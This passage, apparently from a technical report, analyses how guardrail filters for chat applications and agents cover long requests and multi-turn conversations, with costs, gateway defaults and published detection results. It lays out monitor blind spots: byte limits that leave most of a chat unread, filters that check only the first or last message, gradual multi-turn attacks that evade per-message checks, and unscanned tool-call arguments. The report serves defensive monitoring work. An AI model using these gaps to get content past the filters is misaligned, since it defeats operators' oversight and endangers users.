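To calculate its real request coverage and token coverage, an operator needs to know, for every check, how long the text was and how much of it the filter read.

AWS's firewall logs can include both the size of a request's body and the number of bytes inspected. *Help with investigating the cause for blocked request*, a thread on F5's support forum, contains a log entry from August 2023 for a request with a body of 49,642 bytes, of which the firewall inspected 8,192, or 16.5%.

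The firewall also logs a list of the parts of a request that were too long to inspect fully. According to AWS's *Log fields for protection pack (web ACL) traffic*, the list includes only parts that some rule inspects. If no rule inspects the body, an oversized body won't appear on the list, even though the firewall has read none of it.

LiteLLM records how many characters it sends to Azure's Prompt Shields for each check, even if the operator hasn't entered any prices. The operator can compare this number with the prompt's length to see how much of the prompt was checked. LiteLLM stops after the first flagged piece, which lowers the figure for some blocked requests, so coverage is more accurate when calculated from requests that passed. Model Armor reports how much it scanned only for its virus scan. For its other filters, the operator has to measure each text before sending it and keep the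 results that show a scan was skipped.

The record should also include the verdict, the reason for any skipped check and what the application then did with the text. Otherwise an operator can't tell whether a long request got a fuller review or went straight to the model. The record should also include the limit in force at the time. Model Armor's injection filter has had three limits since May 2025, and an average over the whole period wouldn't describe any of them.

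None of this requires the operator to store what people wrote. AWS's firewall, for example, logs how much of a request body it read but never the body's contents. But the operator can't tell from lengths alone whether the unread text was harmful. That still requires reading a random sample of requests in full, with whatever privacy safeguards the service needs.

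## Whether the start of a session speaks for the rest

A chat application usually resends the whole conversation at each turn, so the operator has to decide what the filter should read. The filter can check only the opening turns, each new message alone, or each new message together with the conversation so far.

Checking only the opening makes sense if people reveal early what they want. A customer who starts by asking about shoes will probably keep asking about shoes, and the check takes the same amount of computation however long the session lasts.

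A filter that checks each new message alone processes all of the text once, and a long harmless history can't affect its result for the newest message. But without the earlier messages, it can't determine what "now do the same for the other one" refers to.

A filter that also reads the history solves that problem. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) define the kind of harm that calls for this as a session in which every message scores below the filter's threshold when read alone, but at least one exceeds it when read with the earlier conversation. For example, a hospital employee might mention that Patient A is Maria Novak, then paste in Patient A's diagnosis twenty turns later. Anthropic's exchange classifier also reads a reply together with its conversation.

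### How a byte limit behaves as a chat grows

An operator can end up checking only the opening without meaning to. Suppose each turn (a question with its answer) adds 1,600 bytes, or 400 tokens, to the conversation, and the filter reads the first 8 kilobytes of every request, as AWS's firewall does for some services. Five turns fill 8,000 of the 8,192 bytes, so the filter stops reading 192 bytes into the sixth turn. From then on it reads the same text in every request and will normally return the same result.

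By turn 50, the conversation is 80,000 bytes long and the window covers about 10% of it. The limit doesn't save much work either. Over the 50 turns, the filter reads about 98,000 tokens, nearly five times the length of the whole conversation, all from the first 2,048 tokens.

A bug can also make a filter check only the start of a session. According to Kong's changelog, version 3.8.0.0 of its gateway fixed a fault in the prompt filter. When an operator had turned off history checking, the filter checked the user's first request instead of the last.

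### What each policy costs

If a filter rereads the history at each of n turns, and each turn adds t tokens, it reads this many tokens in total:

Total = t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1) / 2

Kim (2026) uses the same sum in *Defensive M2S* to count the tokens needed to train a guard on every stage of a conversation. For 50 turns of 400 tokens, the total is 400 × 1,275 = 510,000 tokens. The table compares this total with those of other policies.

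| What the filter reads | Tokens read over 50 turns | Share of the conversation covered |
|---|---|---|
| First three turns only | 1,200 | 6% |
| First 8 kilobytes at every turn | 98,000 | 10% |
| Each new turn alone | 20,000 | 100% |
| Each new turn with the four before it | 96,000 | 100% |
| Each new turn with the whole history | 510,000 | 100% |

At Azure's $1.52 per million tokens, reading the whole conversation once costs 3 cents, while rereading the history with each request costs 78 cents. Doubling the conversation's length would double the first cost and roughly quadruple the second.

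Reading each turn with the four before it uses slightly fewer tokens than rereading the first 8 kilobytes, and it covers the whole conversation. An operator could also check each turn alone and reread the whole conversation at every tenth turn, which would take 80,000 tokens in total. Harm that shows only in the full history might then go unnoticed for up to nine turns.

### Remembering instead of rereading

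A guard that is a language model can store its intermediate results and process only the new text at each turn, much as streaming monitors do within a reply. In the example, it would process 20,000 tokens instead of 510,000. It still has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, and the operator needs memory to keep the results between turns. If the earlier text changes, the guard can't reuse the stored results from that point on.

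A running summary takes less space than the full history. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on 100-turn dialogues that required them to track a changing situation. Accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when the models had the full history, but held up when a summary of the current situation replaced it. These were reasoning tasks, not safety checks, and a solver program had verified every summary. A guard has no such program to confirm that its summary includes everything relevant to safety.

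"The user asked about a hospital report" is a fair summary of the message that identifies Patient A as Maria Novak. But it leaves out her name, so the filter can't recognise the later diagnosis as hers. Summaries can omit details like this because whoever writes them has to guess what will matter later.

Keeping a separate list of names doesn't necessarily help. Mishra and colleagues recorded the people, places and other details mentioned in a session. A simple score based on this record and two other signals did worse than guessing on sessions in which a user gradually collected facts about someone. The harmless sessions used for comparison were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names than the harmful ones.

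Their signals were also slow to compute because the software reprocessed the whole session at every turn. Processing a new turn took 73 milliseconds in an 8-turn session and 1,743 milliseconds in a 128-turn session. A stored record saves time only if the filter can update it without reprocessing earlier turns.

### What the opening turns reveal

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested AI models for undesirable behaviour such as flattery, first on opening turns and then throughout real conversations. The two tests ranked the 15 models similarly (correlation 0.73), but every model broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening queries. For Grok 4.7, which broke the fewest rules in the conversations, the share rose from 32% to 39%. The share rose partly because conversations contain more replies in which a model can break a rule. Opening turns may therefore work well for comparing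 models, but they don't reliably show whether a particular conversation is free of problems.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the share of safe replies fell as users kept pursuing a harmful goal, and that a safe reply on the first turn didn't guarantee safe replies later.

A conversation may still show early signs of where it is going. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 automated attacks of up to eight turns and tried to predict which would succeed. They turned each message into a list of numbers representing its wording or meaning, then measured how these numbers changed from one message to the next.

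They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random successful attack above a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The first result was 0.99, but almost entirely because of conversation length. Failed attacks ran for all eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of attacks that had lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

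With only the first two turns, the prediction of whether an attack would succeed was still better than chance, while an ordinary guard's was not. But every conversation in the test was an attack, so a guard that correctly flagged them all would also have scored no better than chance, because it would have given successful and failed attacks the same verdict. The early signal is also too weak to justify blocking anyone, since about 70% of the alarms at six turns were wrong.

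Length can distort other tests in the same way. Mishra and colleagues point out that in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has only one. A program could therefore get a perfect score just by counting messages.

### Whether reading the history helps

*DeepContext* (2026) describes a detector that carries a compact internal record from turn to turn. It caught 83% of attacks spread over several turns, while Azure's Prompt Shields caught 11%. The paper attributes Azure's result to judging each prompt in isolation. The two systems differ in other ways too, so memory may not explain the whole gap. DeepContext needed 4.24 turns on average to detect an attack, which suggests that a filter limited to the first three turns would miss many of them.

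A guard can read a whole conversation and still judge it poorly. Mishra and colleagues tested detectors on 750 harmful conversations written by people and 222 ordinary ones, all with three user messages. Of the two small guards that read the full transcripts, Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 had 0.695. The researchers' own detector, trained only on generated conversations, reached 0.919. The harmful and ordinary conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

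Both guards scored close to 1 on the generated conversations, but Llama Guard did far worse on the human-written ones. The main comparison didn't include an ordinary guard that reads each message alone, so it doesn't show how much the conversation history contributed.

Kim tested a shorter history that keeps the user's messages and drops the model's replies, which cut the average conversation from about 3,100 tokens to about 175. Kim trained three guards on both full and shortened conversations and tested them on 2,037 attack conversations. The table gives the percentage they caught. For the shortened version, it uses the best of three layouts.

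| Guard | Full conversation | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 87.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 |

Qwen3Guard's improvement depended on the layout. It caught 93.8% of attacks when the messages were in a hyphenated list but only 33.6% when they were in a numbered one. A guard that reacts so strongly to punctuation could easily do badly on an operator's own format. Kim doesn't report false alarms for this test either, so the guard may have caught more attacks partly by flagging more inputs overall. Dropping the replies also hides cases where the model has already begun to give harmful help.

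Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* that more history made detection worse. They tested a detector that pairs a user's text with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and calculates how training on that pair would change the model's parameters. Harmful requests tend to push the parameters in similar directions. The detector scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

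The test used 537 attack conversations written by people and 2,000 harmless conversations from real users, matched for length. Scoring three messages at a time gave an AUC of 0.76. Scoring single messages worked better and scoring the whole history worked worse, even in long conversations. Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages diluted the signal, much as filler did in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

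Checking single messages did no better than chance (AUC 0.50) against 149 successful automated attacks that built up gradually, and longer windows did even worse. When the researchers applied the detector to a different model, using the whole history worked best, though the results were close to chance. Checking messages individually seems to work when at least one of them is suspicious in itself, but adding history doesn't solve the problem of gradual attacks if the detector can't interpret that history.

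The choice of harmless conversations mattered even more for false alarms. The three-message version had an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were generated, but the threshold chosen on those conversations wrongly flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

### Which messages gateways send for checking

Gateways differ in what they check by default, as the table shows.

| Gateway | Default | Alternative |
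|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, with Amazon's filter | Whole history | Latest user message, or only new text |
| TrueFoundry | Whole history | Last message |
| Apache APISIX | Last message, user's text only | Whole history, all roles |

TrueFoundry's *guardrails overview* recommends the last-message setting for better performance when only the newest message needs checking. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* gives another reason for a similar setting. The filter may flag an old system message, and because the application resends that message with every request, one false alarm could block the rest of the conversation.

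LiteLLM can also store a fingerprint of each piece of text that has passed the filter, then send the filter only new or edited text. The filter would then scan 20,000 tokens for the 50-turn conversation, plus any operator instructions. LiteLLM recommends the full scan for policies that require judging new text together with old.

Drupal's *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for a website-building system, describes two filters that skip earlier messages. If the filters had run at every turn, they would already have checked those messages. But the application supplies the history, which may include text that no filter has seen, for instance when someone imports an old conversation. LiteLLM's fingerprints cover this case, because any text without a stored fingerprint goes to the filter, wherever it is in the conversation.

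### Long agent sessions

An agent may receive one message from the user and then work for a long time on text from tools and documents. If the user describes a task in 100 tokens and the agent makes 40 tool calls that each return 2,000 tokens, the user's words make up about 0.1% of the text.

In a session like this, the latest user message is also the opening. Strands Agents has an option, off by default, to check only that message. With it on, the filter would recheck the same 100 tokens at every step and leave the results of the tool calls largely unchecked, although AWS notes that some policies, such as a list of blocked words, also apply to text outside the parts marked for checking.

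A filter can read all the results an agent receives and still miss what the agent does with them. By default, LiteLLM's connection to Amazon's filter checks message text and the results of the agent's calls to other programs, but not the arguments, which are the details the agent sends in those calls, such as the amount of a payment. agentgateway's *bedrock guardrails* describes a similar default. Operators can turn on argument checks in both.

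A filter usually needs some of the earlier conversation to judge those arguments. Lakera's *screening roles*, from the manual for a commercial checking service, tells developers to include the conversation so that the filter can compare a tool call with the user's request. A $200 refund is reasonable if the customer has asked to return her shoes, but not if she has only asked about opening hours.

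Guards trained on single prompts and replies can do badly on records of an agent's work. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) further trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 cases, each presented in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's run. This raised its F1 on ATBench, a collection of agent runs, by 56.6 points out of 100, so the original guard scored at most 43.4. Its average F1 on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed.

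Pham and colleagues also found that guards' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input. For every public guard they tested, the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one of three test sets. That is a problem for a cascade because it relies on the first classifier's confidence.

Mishra and colleagues report that runs in ATBench average only about nine turns. A guard's good results on them are weak evidence of how well it would monitor an agent that works through hundreds of documents, where the guard would have far more history to read and the user's original request would be much further back.
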